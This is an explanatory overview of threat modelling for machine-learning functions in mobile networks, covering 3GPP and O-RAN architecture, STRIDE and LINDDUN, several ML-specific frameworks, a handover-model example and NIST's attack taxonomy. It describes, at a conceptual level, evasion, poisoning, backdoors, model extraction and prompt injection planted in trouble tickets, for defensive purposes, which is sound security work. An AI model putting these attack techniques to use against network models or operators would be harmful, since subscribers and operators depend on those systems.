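# Threat modelling and secure development of AI and machine-learning systems in telecom: frameworks and standards

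## Machine learning in telecom networks, and the basic terms of its security

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to work out who might attack it, how, and what would stop them. A secure development lifecycle is the set of security activities that a company carries out at each stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. Software companies have done both for about two decades. Telecom companies now need both for network functions in which a machine-learning model makes decisions that engineers' fixed rules used to make. In *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks*, a master's thesis with Nokia as its partner, Kumar (2024) argues that older security models for radio networks cover only hardware and network threats, and so miss attacks on a machine-learning model or its data.

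### The parts of a mobile network

Three parts of a mobile network matter here. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and the functions that control them. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one set of the station's antennas covers, and the network hands a phone over from one cell to the next as it moves. The core network, which sits behind the RAN, checks who a subscriber is, carries data between the phone and the internet, and sets the quality of each connection. Staff use management systems to configure, monitor and repair both the RAN and the core network. Standards documents call these systems OAM, for operations, administration and maintenance.

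Ericsson's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* divides the network into five parts: the RAN, the core, the management and support systems, the transport network (the links between sites) and the interconnect network (the links to other operators). The AI components that Ericsson wants protected are all in the first three, so those are enough to describe where the models are.

A few organisations write most of the rules for these networks. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) specifies 4G and 5G in numbered releases. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, a group of operators and vendors, specifies open interfaces for the RAN so that an operator can buy RAN parts from different companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes specifications from both bodies and has its own committee on AI security.

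### Where the models sit

*AI/ML management*, an article from 3GPP's management working group by Yao, Al-kanani and Mwanje, places machine learning in the RAN, the core and network management. Each has its own time scale and data.

In a conventional RAN, the model runs inside the base station. In an open RAN, it can also run in a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) describes how the O-RAN design splits the base station into a central unit, a distributed unit and a radio unit, and connects them to two RICs through interfaces that carry measurements to the controllers and control actions back. The near-real-time RIC works in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time RIC in loops of more than 1 second. Applications on the faster controller are called xApps and those on the slower one rApps, and either can contain a model. *O-RAN Architecture Overview*,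 from O-RAN SC, the open-source community that builds software to the O-RAN design, puts the near-real-time RIC on the radio side and the non-real-time RIC on the management side. According to the CCI Testbed documentation, third parties can write rApps. The software that steers an operator's base stations may therefore come from a developer that made none of the equipment.

The core has the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which has consisted of two logical functions since Release 17. Lin describes one that trains models and supplies them to others (abbreviated MTLF by 3GPP), and one that uses models to produce analytics and offers the results to the rest of the network (AnLF). According to Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*, an operator can run both in one NWDAF or put them in separate ones. They also give an example of how the analytics are used.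 Up to Release 18, the core's policy function chose quality settings for a data session, applied them, checked the resulting service, and adjusted them, often several times. In Release 19, it can request a prediction of suitable settings from the NWDAF in advance. Other NWDAF analytics flag phones that behave strangely, such as by appearing in an unexpected place or sending traffic that looks like part of a denial-of-service attack.

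Management Data Analytics (MDA) does similar work at the network management level. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) lists alarms, performance measurements, configuration data and NWDAF analytics among MDA's inputs. The core network can therefore pass incorrect analytics on to management. MDA produces statistics, predictions, probable root causes and sometimes recommended actions.

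Some models are sent to the phone, and ETSI compares three ways of delivering them. The control plane, which carries the network's signalling, is strongly protected and stays under the operator's control, but a large model could take up capacity that the signalling needs. The user plane, which carries subscribers' data, has room for large models, but the operator may be unable to see what passes there. Subscribers will still blame the operator if a third party's handover model drops their calls. The third option is a hybrid that sets up the keys over the control plane and sends the model over the user plane.

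### 3GPP's functional loop, with one example

Between September 2020 and March 2022, the 3GPP group responsible for RAN architecture studied how to support machine learning in 5G base stations. According to *RAN3 Completes AI & ML Support Study*, by Centonza, then the group's vice-chair, operators wanted to optimise many variables at once, which rule-based techniques do less well. The group settled on three uses: saving energy, balancing load between cells, and choosing better handovers. It also drew a functional loop that later documents repeatedly refer to.

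Energy saving is an easy example of how a telecom network can use machine learning. A town centre might have one wide cell for coverage and several smaller cells that add capacity in the daytime. At three in the morning, the smaller cells use power but serve almost nobody. In 3GPP's terms, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Definitions of terms, symbols and abbreviations*, a small cell can enter an "energySaving state", in which some of its functions power down but the network can still control it, while a "candidate cell" provides coverage in its place. The simple way to decide when a cell should enter this state is to set a threshold on current load. Kumar lists problems with existing schemes, including poor load predictions, rigid settings, and local savings that make the wider network less efficient. A model that forecasts the next hour's traffic could do better.

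1. Data collection gathers load figures and energy readings from the base station, its neighbours and the phones. It does no processing. Past data goes to training and current data to inference.
2. Model training cleans the past data, fits the forecasting model, and validates and tests it. The finished model then goes to the inference function.
3. Model inference takes the current data and produces an output, for example a forecast that a small cell will stay nearly empty until five o'clock, or directly a decision to switch it off.
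4. The actor carries out the decision. It hands the remaining phones over to the candidate cell and powers the small one down.
5. Feedback records what followed, such as the energy saved and the service that the moved phones received. It returns to data collection, and poor results can trigger retraining.

Another line in the diagram shows reports on the model's performance going from inference back to training. 3GPP foresees two arrangements: training in the management system with inference in the base station, or both in the base station. The choice affects what an attacker can target, because in the first arrangement the trained model has to be sent from the management system to the base station.

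The closed loop also creates a security risk because each decision affects the data later used for retraining. False measurements that enter the loop can cause a wrong switch-off, and retraining on the resulting data can make the error persist.

3GPP deliberately does not standardise the model itself. Centonza explains that this leaves vendors free to choose models and compete on them; the standard covers the inputs and outputs and how they are transmitted. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the specification that followed the study, takes the same approach. It adds that the signalling does not indicate whether a value serves as input, output or feedback, and that base stations do not exchange model-specific performance figures over the RAN's interfaces. A base station can therefore receive a neighbour's load forecast without receiving, over that interface, any performance figures for the model that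 produced it. This approach suits the aim of free competition, but it also allows a vendor to meet the interface specification in full with a model that is easy to fool.

The management group has since defined a workflow for the loop. Yao and colleagues divide the workflow into training, emulation, deployment and inference. In the emulation phase, which 3GPP treats as optional, the model runs in a simulated environment before it is used in the live network.

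### Predictive models, language models and agents

The switch-off model is predictive, meaning it takes measurements and outputs a number or a category. Generative models create new content, and large language models, the kind most relevant to telecom, create text, program code or configuration files. An agent is a software system that combines such a model with interfaces to other software and carries out tasks with some autonomy. The difference matters for security because an attacker usually has to alter measurements to mislead a predictive model, while a sentence in a trouble ticket can mislead a language model.

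ETSI is fairly reserved about using generative AI in the network. It considers traditional models sufficient for many tasks, including anomaly detection, predictive maintenance and root-cause analysis, and sees generative models as suitable for customer care or for reviewing network errors after they occur. It also allows for combining them, so that a traditional model might detect a new kind of attack and a generative model might then write and deploy firewall rules against it. This would give the generative model considerable authority over network security.

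It is hard to tell how far each has spread, partly because many of the numbers come from companies that sell AI. PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* reports a Google Cloud survey in which 56% of telecom executives said their organisations use agents in production. The article's examples cover very different jobs. Deutsche Telekom has an agent that watches the radio network, detects anomalies and starts corrective actions on its own. The operator claims that work which took about an hour now takes minutes. Telefónica uses agents to adjust routing and computing resources during traffic spikes. AT&T's agents answer billing questions, among other things.

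Heavy Reading's *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025) covers network operations specifically and shows slower adoption. Over 74% of operators plan to deploy agents across several operations processes within two years. Between 42% and 45% expect to have the first kinds within one year, mostly agents that handle service assurance or recommend repairs for staff to approve. Operators expect agents that act without human involvement to come later, and Heavy Reading calls even this outlook optimistic. The two surveys need not conflict, because an operator with ten customer-service agents and none in network operations would still count towards Google Cloud's 56%.

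The 2026 surveys provide more evidence about spending and intentions. de Looper, in *Nvidia State of AI in Telecommunications*, reports that 89% of operators in a survey with roughly 1,000 respondents plan to raise AI spending in 2026. NVIDIA, which ran the survey and sells AI hardware, writes in *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* that companies have deployed generative and agentic AI from the back office to the network. In Mobile World Live's *Industry Survey Report 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents named making the most of AI as the industry's biggest issue. Mobile World Live interprets this as a sign of a move from pilots to production, but a question about priorities is weak evidence of such a move.

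This evidence suggests that network operators are starting to use agents that recommend actions, and that a few named operators already run agents that act alone. Whether agents belong inside the future 6G core is disputed. Neither the figures nor 3GPP's specifications show how many predictive models run in live base stations, though the specifications do show that vendors and operators want such models to work together.

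### Asset, threat, vulnerability, risk, control

These words have precise meanings in security, though several of them mean the same thing in ordinary speech. The switch-off model helps to distinguish them.

An asset is anything worth protecting. Here the assets include the forecasting model and its training data, but the one subscribers care about is coverage. A threat is something harmful that could happen to an asset, such as an attacker making a busy cell look idle so that the base station powers it down in the evening rush. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as an inference function that accepts outside load reports without checking them against the cell's own counters. If the vendor adds this check, the vulnerability is gone but the threat remains, because the attacker may still want to shut down the cell and may look for another way to do it.

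Risk combines the likelihood of a threat with the harm it would do. An unchecked load report carries a small risk for a cell in a shopping street with four half-empty neighbours. The risk is much larger for a cell beside a hospital where the only candidate cell is close to its limit, even though the software is identical.

A control is a safeguard that lowers the likelihood or the harm. Checking the load reports lowers the likelihood. A fixed rule outside the model that lets a cell power down only if the candidate cell has spare capacity lowers the harm, even when the model is entirely wrong. 3GPP's energy-saving procedure already allows such rules. Under the 3GPP text reproduced in iTecSpec's *Solutions for energy saving*, an operator's policies can forbid energy saving during certain hours and set load thresholds, and the base station also considers the state of the candidate cell. 3GPP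 presents these as conditions for running the network properly, but a threat modeller can count them as controls.

A threat model is a structured account of what an operator or vendor protects, who might attack it and how, and what the operator or vendor does about it. It has to cover more than the machine-learning model. Ericsson points out that an attacker who exploits an ordinary flaw in a server or data store could compromise the AI system on it without knowing it was there.

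The secure development lifecycle is the routine that produces threat models and acts on them. For the switch-off function, the vendor would draw up the threat model at the design stage, check the origin of the data before training, test the model with false load reports before release, monitor its decisions in service, and repeat some of these steps at each retraining. At retirement, the vendor would delete the model and its data. Without this lifecycle, even an excellent threat model goes out of date as the vendor retrains the model every week.

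### Five classes of attack

ETSI sorts attacks on AI systems into five classes, which it takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and applies them to telecom uses one by one. In plain terms, with examples from the same network:

- Evasion: an attacker changes a model's input at the time of use so that its output is wrong. False measurements that make a full cell look empty, and so trigger a switch-off, are evasion.
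- Poisoning: an attacker tampers with training data, or with the model, so that the model learns or keeps unwanted behaviour. Several weeks of false reports could teach the switch-off model that a certain cell is always quiet on Friday evenings.
- Privacy attack: an attacker extracts information about the training data or about the model itself. Somebody who can put enough questions to a traffic forecaster might learn when a particular building empties, or collect enough answers to copy the vendor's model.
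- Supply-chain attack: an attacker tampers with data, a model or a software library before it reaches the company that uses it. A third-party rApp could arrive with a manipulated model inside and look like any other update.
- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. The attacker can type them into a customer chatbot, or plant them in a trouble ticket that an operations agent will open later.

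Sources define the classes differently. Ericsson, which follows NIST's 2023 edition, has three classes and counts prompt injection as a form of evasion. It also counts tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning, whereas ETSI's one-line definition of poisoning mentions only training data. ETSI lists manipulated training data under both supply chain and poisoning, so a doctored data set from a supplier belongs to both. The two classes overlap because "supply chain" describes how the attacker gets in and "poisoning" describes what happens to the model. A team that compares two threat models should check which definitions each one uses before counting the threats.

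### Which documents bind anyone

Telecom documents on AI security differ greatly in how binding they are, even though they have similar cover pages and numbering.

3GPP separates study items, which examine whether and how something could work, from work items, which produce the actual specification. The result of a study usually appears as a technical report (TR). The loop described above comes from one such report, TR 37.817, which recommended the framework as a guideline for the later work. ETSI marks the difference with verbs. Under its drafting rules, "shall" states a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. ETSI's telecom report lists "should" and "may" among its permitted verbs but not "shall", so a vendor cannot strictly comply with the report or violate it.

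A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), for example, is a TS and includes "shall" in its list of verbs. A requirement binds a company only if the company claims to meet the specification, or if a contract or a regulator holds it to the specification. The O-RAN ALLIANCE produced this text, and ETSI publishes it "as is" and disclaims any warranty of its accuracy, so an ETSI cover does not show that ETSI wrote or vouches for the content. Readers can also mistake a draft for a version to build from. The cover of 3GPP's *NR and NG-RAN Overall Description* (2025), a working version of TS 38.300, states that the document "shall not be implemented" and refers readers to 3GPP's partner organisations for the versions that vendors should use.

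A European Standard (EN) goes through a wider approval process that includes a vote by national standards bodies. Those bodies must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. The EU cites some European Standards in its Official Journal in support of a particular law. A product that meets one of these cited standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

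Laws bind everyone within their scope, even those who haven't agreed to follow any standard, and authorities can enforce them by issuing fines or keeping a product off the market. Laws tend to state the required result, such as a product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and leave the engineering detail to standards.

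## Threat-modelling methods and how they are adapted to machine learning

A threat-modelling method is a procedure for finding threats. Security teams often use one together with a list of known attacks. In following a method, a team draws its own system and works out what could happen to each part, so it can find threats that nobody has published, whereas a list covers only what its compilers knew. Kumar sees a use for both. A method can seem too abstract to people who face a new system and know little about how such systems fail. A list gives them examples to start from, as long as they don't treat it as complete. The main lists for AI come from NIST, the research organisation MITRE, and OWASP, an open community for software security.

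### Four questions and three places to start

OWASP sums up threat modelling in four questions:

1. What are we working on? The team sets the scope, usually with a diagram of how data moves, and notes the assets, the entry points and the possible attackers.
2. What can go wrong? The team looks for threats, either by brainstorming or with a structured method.
3. What are we going to do about it? For each threat, the team accepts the risk, removes the weak point, adds a control, or passes the risk to somebody else.
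4. Did we do a good job? The team judges whether the result is good enough for this system.

Some teams take an asset-centred approach and start with the assets whose loss would most harm the business. This makes priorities easy to set, but an asset's value changes over time, and the team can overlook a minor asset that gives access to a major one. For example, an operator that guards its switch-off model closely might forget the old log server that holds a password for the training data.

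A team using an attack-centred method starts with the attacks it considers likely. It can react quickly to new techniques, but it tends to miss attacks that nobody has described yet and to spend too much effort on well-known ones. Listing the attacks also takes expertise.

A system-centred team begins with how the system works, which suits the design stage. But in a large network, the diagram can become too large to manage. If the team then reduces it to a single box marked "base station", the diagram hides the threats inside that box. Kumar recommends combining the three approaches.

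### STRIDE and LINDDUN

STRIDE is one of the most widely used methods. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft, in 1999 according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. The name consists of the initials of six kinds of threat, and each one violates a property that a secure system should have:

- Spoofing violates authenticity. The attacker poses as someone else, for example by logging in to a management system as an engineer.
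- Tampering violates integrity. The attacker changes data or the system itself, such as a cell's power settings.
- Repudiation violates non-repudiation. Someone does something and can later deny it, perhaps because they deleted the log entry.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality. Subscriber records reach someone who has no right to them.
- Denial of service violates availability. The attacker overloads a function until legitimate users can't reach it.
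- Elevation of privilege violates authorisation. A user with few rights gains more, such as an administrator's.

An analyst usually applies these categories to a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the one under study), processes, data flows and data stores. In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst considers which of the six threats apply to each element, and in STRIDE-per-interaction, which apply to each exchange between elements. At this stage the analyst only needs to record that someone could alter the load reports, not how they would do it. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into the lifecycle of machine-learning models, has a security engineer, a solution architect and a data scientist go through the diagram together and record the probability and impact of each threat for each kind of element.

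LINDDUN does for privacy what STRIDE does for security. Deng created it in 2010 on the pattern of STRIDE-per-element. Kumar lists seven categories, which the handover records of an operator can illustrate:

- Linkability: someone can tell that two records belong to the same phone.
- Identifiability: someone can tell whose phone it is.
- Non-repudiation: a subscriber can't deny having been in a certain cell.
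- Detectability: someone can tell that a record exists, even without reading it.
- Disclosure of information: someone reads a record without permission.
- Unawareness: subscribers don't know that the operator collects the records.
- Non-compliance: the operator breaks the law or its own privacy policy.

A log that proves which phone was in which cell provides non-repudiation, which STRIDE treats as a safeguard and LINDDUN treats as a threat. A team that uses both methods therefore has to decide how much proof it needs. A LINDDUN analysis has three steps: model the system, look for threats element by element, then rank and treat them. Kumar reports that companies that have tried LINDDUN find it comprehensive but complex, and it requires considerable privacy expertise.

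### The argument that STRIDE misses machine-learning threats

Several researchers argue that an ordinary STRIDE analysis will overlook attacks on a machine-learning model. The argument has four premises:

1. STRIDE comes from conventional software, where developers write the rules and a security flaw is a definite mistake in the code or the configuration.
2. A machine-learning model takes its rules from data. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, stress that an algorithm infers the model's decision logic and that no developer writes it down.
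3. An attacker can therefore change what the system does by supplying data, without touching the code. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, note that conventional software has no training data, so this way in does not exist there.
4. Analysts who know only conventional attacks won't think of this when they go through the six categories. Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Security Threat Modeling for AI-based System Architecture*, accept that teams can adapt generic methods to machine learning, but only with expertise in both fields, which is scarce.

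Others reply that STRIDE's six categories already cover these attacks. They count poisoning as tampering with training data, and model extraction as information disclosure. Kumar adopts a similar mapping from Karaçay and colleagues, in which tampering includes any alteration of the model or its data. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a framework for generative AI, emphasizes the difference between definite software flaws and the statistical failures of machine learning, but it keeps STRIDE's categories and reinterprets them. It extends tampering to include the contamination of training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking, or getting a language model to ignore its restrictions.

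This reply rebuts the claim that STRIDE has too few categories, but it does not address the point about expertise. A team can know what tampering is and still not recognise several weeks of slightly false load reports as tampering.

Giving a machine-learning attack a familiar label can also lead to the wrong control. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how software developers and lawyers tended to equate machine-learning failures with traditional attacks such as data theft, and argues that the differences matter. For example, an attacker may extract a model using only queries that the system permits, so encryption and passwords, the usual remedies for information disclosure, won't stop the attack.

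Evasion fits STRIDE's categories worst. For example, a subscriber's phone that reports false signal strengths uses its real identity, alters no stored data and gains no extra rights. An analyst can classify this as tampering only by treating the measurement as part of the system before it reaches the base station. STRIDE therefore needs a definition of what each category covers in machine learning.

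### Mauri and Damiani's adaptation

Mauri and Damiani also call their method STRIDE-AI, but it is separate from the 2026 framework of that name. They first divide the machine-learning lifecycle into data management, model learning, model tuning, deployment and maintenance. The analyst then lists the assets at each stage in six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as architecture and hardware designs).

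The next part comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers developed for military equipment and later used in aerospace and manufacturing. For each asset, the team writes down its intended function, what that function depends on, and which defects could prevent it, with their causes and effects. The security analyst then maps each failure mode to a threat. Mauri and Damiani provide questions for the discussion, including how someone could misuse the asset and what has gone wrong with it before.

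Developers use validation data to check a model during training, and they often stop training when the error on this data starts to rise, because this suggests that the model is memorising its training examples. A single altered item in the validation data may be enough to cause a false rise and end training too early. A team that protected only the training data would miss this threat.

To connect failure modes with STRIDE, Mauri and Damiani redefine the six security properties for machine learning:

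| Property | Meaning for a machine-learning system | Threat that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Others can verify that the model produced an output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised third parties can't change or add to information anywhere in the lifecycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Information disclosure |
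| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The definition of availability differs most from ordinary usage. A model counts as unavailable if poisoning has made its answers worthless, even if it answers every request on time.

They also give a more formal definition of confidentiality for training data. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it, and let *F′* be a model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if, for every entry *e*, someone who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F′*. A nearest-neighbour model fails badly because it answers each query by looking up the closest training example,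 so whoever receives the model also receives the data. Taken strictly, the definition rules out any model that learns anything specific from a single entry, so in practice a team would have to decide how much difference it can tolerate.

The tables that assign threats to assets should be used with care. The table for data assets lists four properties for raw data but omits integrity, although its known attacks include secretly modifying raw data, which is tampering by Mauri and Damiani's definition. Anyone who copied this row into a telecom threat model would omit tampering with phone measurements, which are raw data.

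The authors try the method on a solar-power company's system for predicting equipment failures. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company adds labels on its own platform, then streams the labelled data to another platform for training. An attacker could tamper with this data by injecting false readings or flipping the labels on genuine ones. The loggers' signatures rule out injected readings but not flipped labels, because the company adds the labels after the signing.

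The same analysis found a way to attack the trained model without changing its parameters. Someone with remote access could make it run on a general-purpose processor instead of a graphics processor, which would double the delay and make the predictions out of date. Outdated predictions would probably do more harm in a base station than at a solar plant, because a moving phone can lose its connection while it waits.

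### Tools that start from assets

Analysts who use this method match failure modes to threats by hand, and Mauri and Damiani tested it on one system without outside users. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) criticise both points in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, and they built a tool called ThreatFinderAI to automate the matching. The user draws the architecture with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol has a category that the tool can look up in published attack catalogues to suggest threats and controls. The user keeps the suggestions that apply.

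In a test of the tool, four experts first built a threat model of a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They worked without the tool and found 44 threats. Seven people who reported no knowledge of cybersecurity then modelled the same platform with the tool, whose database held 96 threats, including all 44. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist. The seven participants' ratings for ease of use ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62.

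These results are encouraging but weak. The database already contained every threat the experts had found, so the test showed that some beginners can pick relevant threats from a list, but not that they can discover new ones. No comparable group of beginners tried the task without the tool. Users also had to filter out the less relevant suggestions themselves.

A second trial was at a law firm considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The firm named its customer data as the key asset and set aside the case files because a third party supplied them. One of the two risks left at the end was a legal dispute over copyrighted material in those files, and the tool's simulation put the expected loss at about twice that from data-protection fines. The firm caught this risk in time, but its first ranking of assets could have led it to miss the risk.

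Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, object to methods that take one attack at a time and check whether each step would work against a product. The team has to repeat the analysis for every new attack, and it needs to see inside systems that often belong to suppliers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose working in the opposite direction. For each vulnerability, the team records what power it would give an attacker over eight types of asset:

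- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate
- the criteria for validation and monitoring
- the results of validation and monitoring

The team then looks up which attacks that power makes possible. When researchers publish a new attack, the team can use its existing records.

They distinguish nine such powers: four degrees of reading an asset, four degrees of writing to it, and the power to withhold it. The most useful one for telecom is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read the rest. Every subscriber's phone has this power over a training set of phone measurements. Powers usually weaken as they pass along the lifecycle. For example, someone who can change a training set at will can only influence the model trained on it.

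This vocabulary also helps an operator that buys a model and can't see how the vendor trained it. The operator can write down an assumption, for example that outsiders could at most contribute to the training data, and require the vendor to justify it. The Intel paper's case study is a language-model system that retrieves company documents, so the method's value for a radio network can only be inferred.

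Later proposals mostly make the asset lists longer. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adds experiment records, monitoring dashboards and audit logs, and specifies which assets each of four attacker types can reach. A longer list does not by itself show that a team will find more threats. *STRIDE-AI* has analysts mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data-flow diagram, then go through the six STRIDE categories at each boundary.

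### Kumar's framework for the radio access network

Kumar designed a method specifically for machine-learning features in the RAN. It had to classify attacks, assets and attackers in a structured way and suit any present or future feature of this kind. It also had to be simple enough for people outside security and easy to extend as new attacks appear.

Kumar's scope is narrower than the requirements suggest. Kumar considers only predictive models in physical base stations, and assumes the base station is secure because existing measures already deal with attacks on it. This keeps the focus on the model but leaves out the ordinary server flaws that Ericsson warns about.

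The procedure follows OWASP's four questions and has five steps:

1. Understand the scenario: where the feature runs, what kind of algorithm it uses, where its data comes from and where its output goes. If the model replaces an older algorithm, the team should consider keeping the old one as a fallback.
2. Define the assets.
3. Identify the attackers.
4. Map possible threats to those assets and attackers.
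5. Choose counter-strategies.

Kumar puts assets into four main classes. The data class covers training and inference data, and the model class covers the parameters and the model as a whole. The environment class covers where the data comes from, where the output goes and the computing resources. The frameworks and processes class covers data collection, training and deployment, along with the software libraries they rely on. A fifth class, "other", holds anything the team notices later.

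Potential attackers fall into six groups from the operator's perspective: the operator's own staff, its outsourced teams, the developers of the feature, the feature's maintenance team, other employees of the developing company, and all other third parties. The team rates how much each group knows about the model and which of five capabilities it has: control of training data, of the model, of live input data or of source code, and query access. In most research on model theft, query access means sending inputs to a model. An attacker has few chances to do that at a base station, so Kumar adds a passive form, where the attacker only observes the inputs and outputs.

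The case study concerns a predictive feature in a physical base station. The feature uses measurements from phones to optimise resources, much as load balancing does. Three team members modelled it independently and then reviewed the results together. A wider group, including people outside security and machine learning, commented on the outcome.

In the capability ratings, the maintenance team is the most powerful group, with all five capabilities. The developers have two, control of the model and control of the source code. Third parties have only control of the source code, which they could gain through an open-source library.

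Kumar then checked 14 attacks, mostly from NIST's taxonomy, and kept nine. Six of the nine require access inside the base station, including optimised evasion, model poisoning and model extraction. Outsiders can carry out two others. They can flood the model with input from fake phones until it is unusable, or infer general facts about the training data from configuration changes on their own phones. The ninth attack, a backdoor, is a hidden trigger planted during training. It would normally need inside access too, but an outsider who controlled enough phones could attempt it.

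One of the five rejected attacks is membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Kumar reasons that outsiders can't see the model's direct output and insiders can already read the data.

The resulting threat model is mainly about insiders, as expected when the base station is assumed to be secure. The ratings also don't quite match the results. The capability table lists third parties as having no control over the model's input data, but a third party who can flood the model with fake phones has some.

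Kumar acknowledges that the framework does not cover generative models and may be incomplete for cloud-based base stations. The counter-strategies are suggestions that still need a cost-benefit analysis. Kumar applied the framework to a single feature and could not evaluate how well it scales. People from other fields understood it, though some needed detailed explanations of the attacks. The thesis gives no figure for how closely the three analysts agreed before they compared results, which would have been a good test of whether different analysts apply the method consistently.

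### A worked example: a handover model

Consider a model in a base station that chooses the next cell for a moving phone. The details are illustrative, but the data flows follow 3GPP's loop:

1. The vendor supplies the first version of the model and its software libraries to the operator's management system.
2. Phones measure the signal strength of nearby cells and report it to the base station.
3. Neighbouring base stations send forecasts of their load.
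4. The model combines these inputs and names a target cell, and the base station hands the phone over.
5. The base station records whether the connection held. It sends this result to the management system with the measurements, and the result serves as the label for training.
6. The management system trains a new version of the model and sends it back.

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data passes between parts that different parties control, or that have different levels of protection. This system has four. They lie between the phones and the base station, between the base station and its neighbours, between the base station and the management system, and between the management system and the vendor. With the flows and boundaries in place, the team can go through STRIDE at each stage of the lifecycle:

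| | Data collection and training | Delivery of the model | Inference and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Fake phones send invented measurements | A server poses as the management system and sends its own model | A device poses as a neighbouring base station and sends false load forecasts |
| Tampering | An insider relabels dropped connections as successful handovers | An attacker changes the model's parameters in storage or in transit | A phone reports false signal strengths, and the model picks the wrong cell |
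| Repudiation | A technician edits training data and deletes the log | Nobody can prove who approved a new version | The vendor denies that its model chose a bad target, and no record exists |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies measurement histories that show how phones moved | Someone copies the model file | An insider records inputs and outputs and trains a copy |
| Denial of service | Junk data makes the retrained model useless | An attacker blocks updates, so an outdated model stays in use | Another process uses up the processor, and decisions come too late |
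| Elevation of privilege | An account that may only supply data gains the right to start training | A doctored model file runs code on the base station when it loads | The attacker uses the compromised model process to change other radio settings |

Most of these threats have familiar remedies. For example, the management system can sign each model so that the base station rejects any other. The tampering row needs more care because the label is created only after the handover. Signing only the phone's measurements would leave the label exposed, as at the solar plant, so the base station should sign the measurements and the label together. This won't help against a genuine phone that reports false values, because the base station would sign those too. The base station could compare the phone's report with those from nearby phones, and return to the older rule-based handover if too many connections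 drop.

A record of each decision and the model version behind it would let the team check the vendor's denial. In a LINDDUN analysis, the same record would be a privacy risk if it included phone identities, because it would show people's movements. The team could leave the identities out and keep the cell, the model version and the result, which are enough to trace a bad model.

The team can check whether it has done a good job by replaying false measurements and flipped labels in a simulated network and seeing which controls react. It should also reopen the threat model whenever the data flows change. For instance, if the operator later buys neighbouring base stations from another vendor, their load forecasts will come from software the team has never examined, so the team should review the threats under "Inference and feedback" in the table again.

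## Catalogues of attacks on AI systems, and their use for telecom

For each known attack, a catalogue gives a name, a description of what the attacker needs, and often advice on defence. It also draws finer distinctions than STRIDE. For example, "tampering with training data" is a single cell in a STRIDE table, but NIST's catalogue divides it into several attacks. An attacker has to poison a detector differently to make it raise constant false alarms than to make it miss a single kind of traffic, and the team needs a separate test for each.

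A catalogue also gives companies a common reference. An operator can ask a vendor how it tested for "AML.T0020", and both can look up the entry. They need to use the same version, though, because some catalogues now change every month.

### NIST's taxonomy

ETSI, Ericsson and Kumar all borrow their attack terms from NIST. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), separates predictive from generative systems, then classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

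Attacks on a predictive system happen either in the training stage (poisoning) or after deployment (evasion and privacy attacks). The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), or to learn about its data or design. With generative systems, attackers may have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions the developer placed on the model.

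The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the data that the model receives in use
- control of the source code, including open-source libraries
- query access
- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can't choose the labels on the training examples

Kumar's five capabilities for base stations include all of these except the last. An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing and work through its normal interfaces. A vendor's own developer could mount a white-box attack on a handover model. A subscriber is in a weaker position than the usual black-box attacker, because they can observe which cell their phone ends up in but not the model's direct output.

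Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding servers and software to ordinary security catalogues. They also say that existing defences are poor. No mathematical proof of security exists for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against evasion, with one team defeating 13 of them. Three approaches have held up better. Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. Randomised smoothing uses the answer the model gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Formal verification checks the model's output mathematically. The first two usually make the model less accurate, and formal verification needs a lot of computation.

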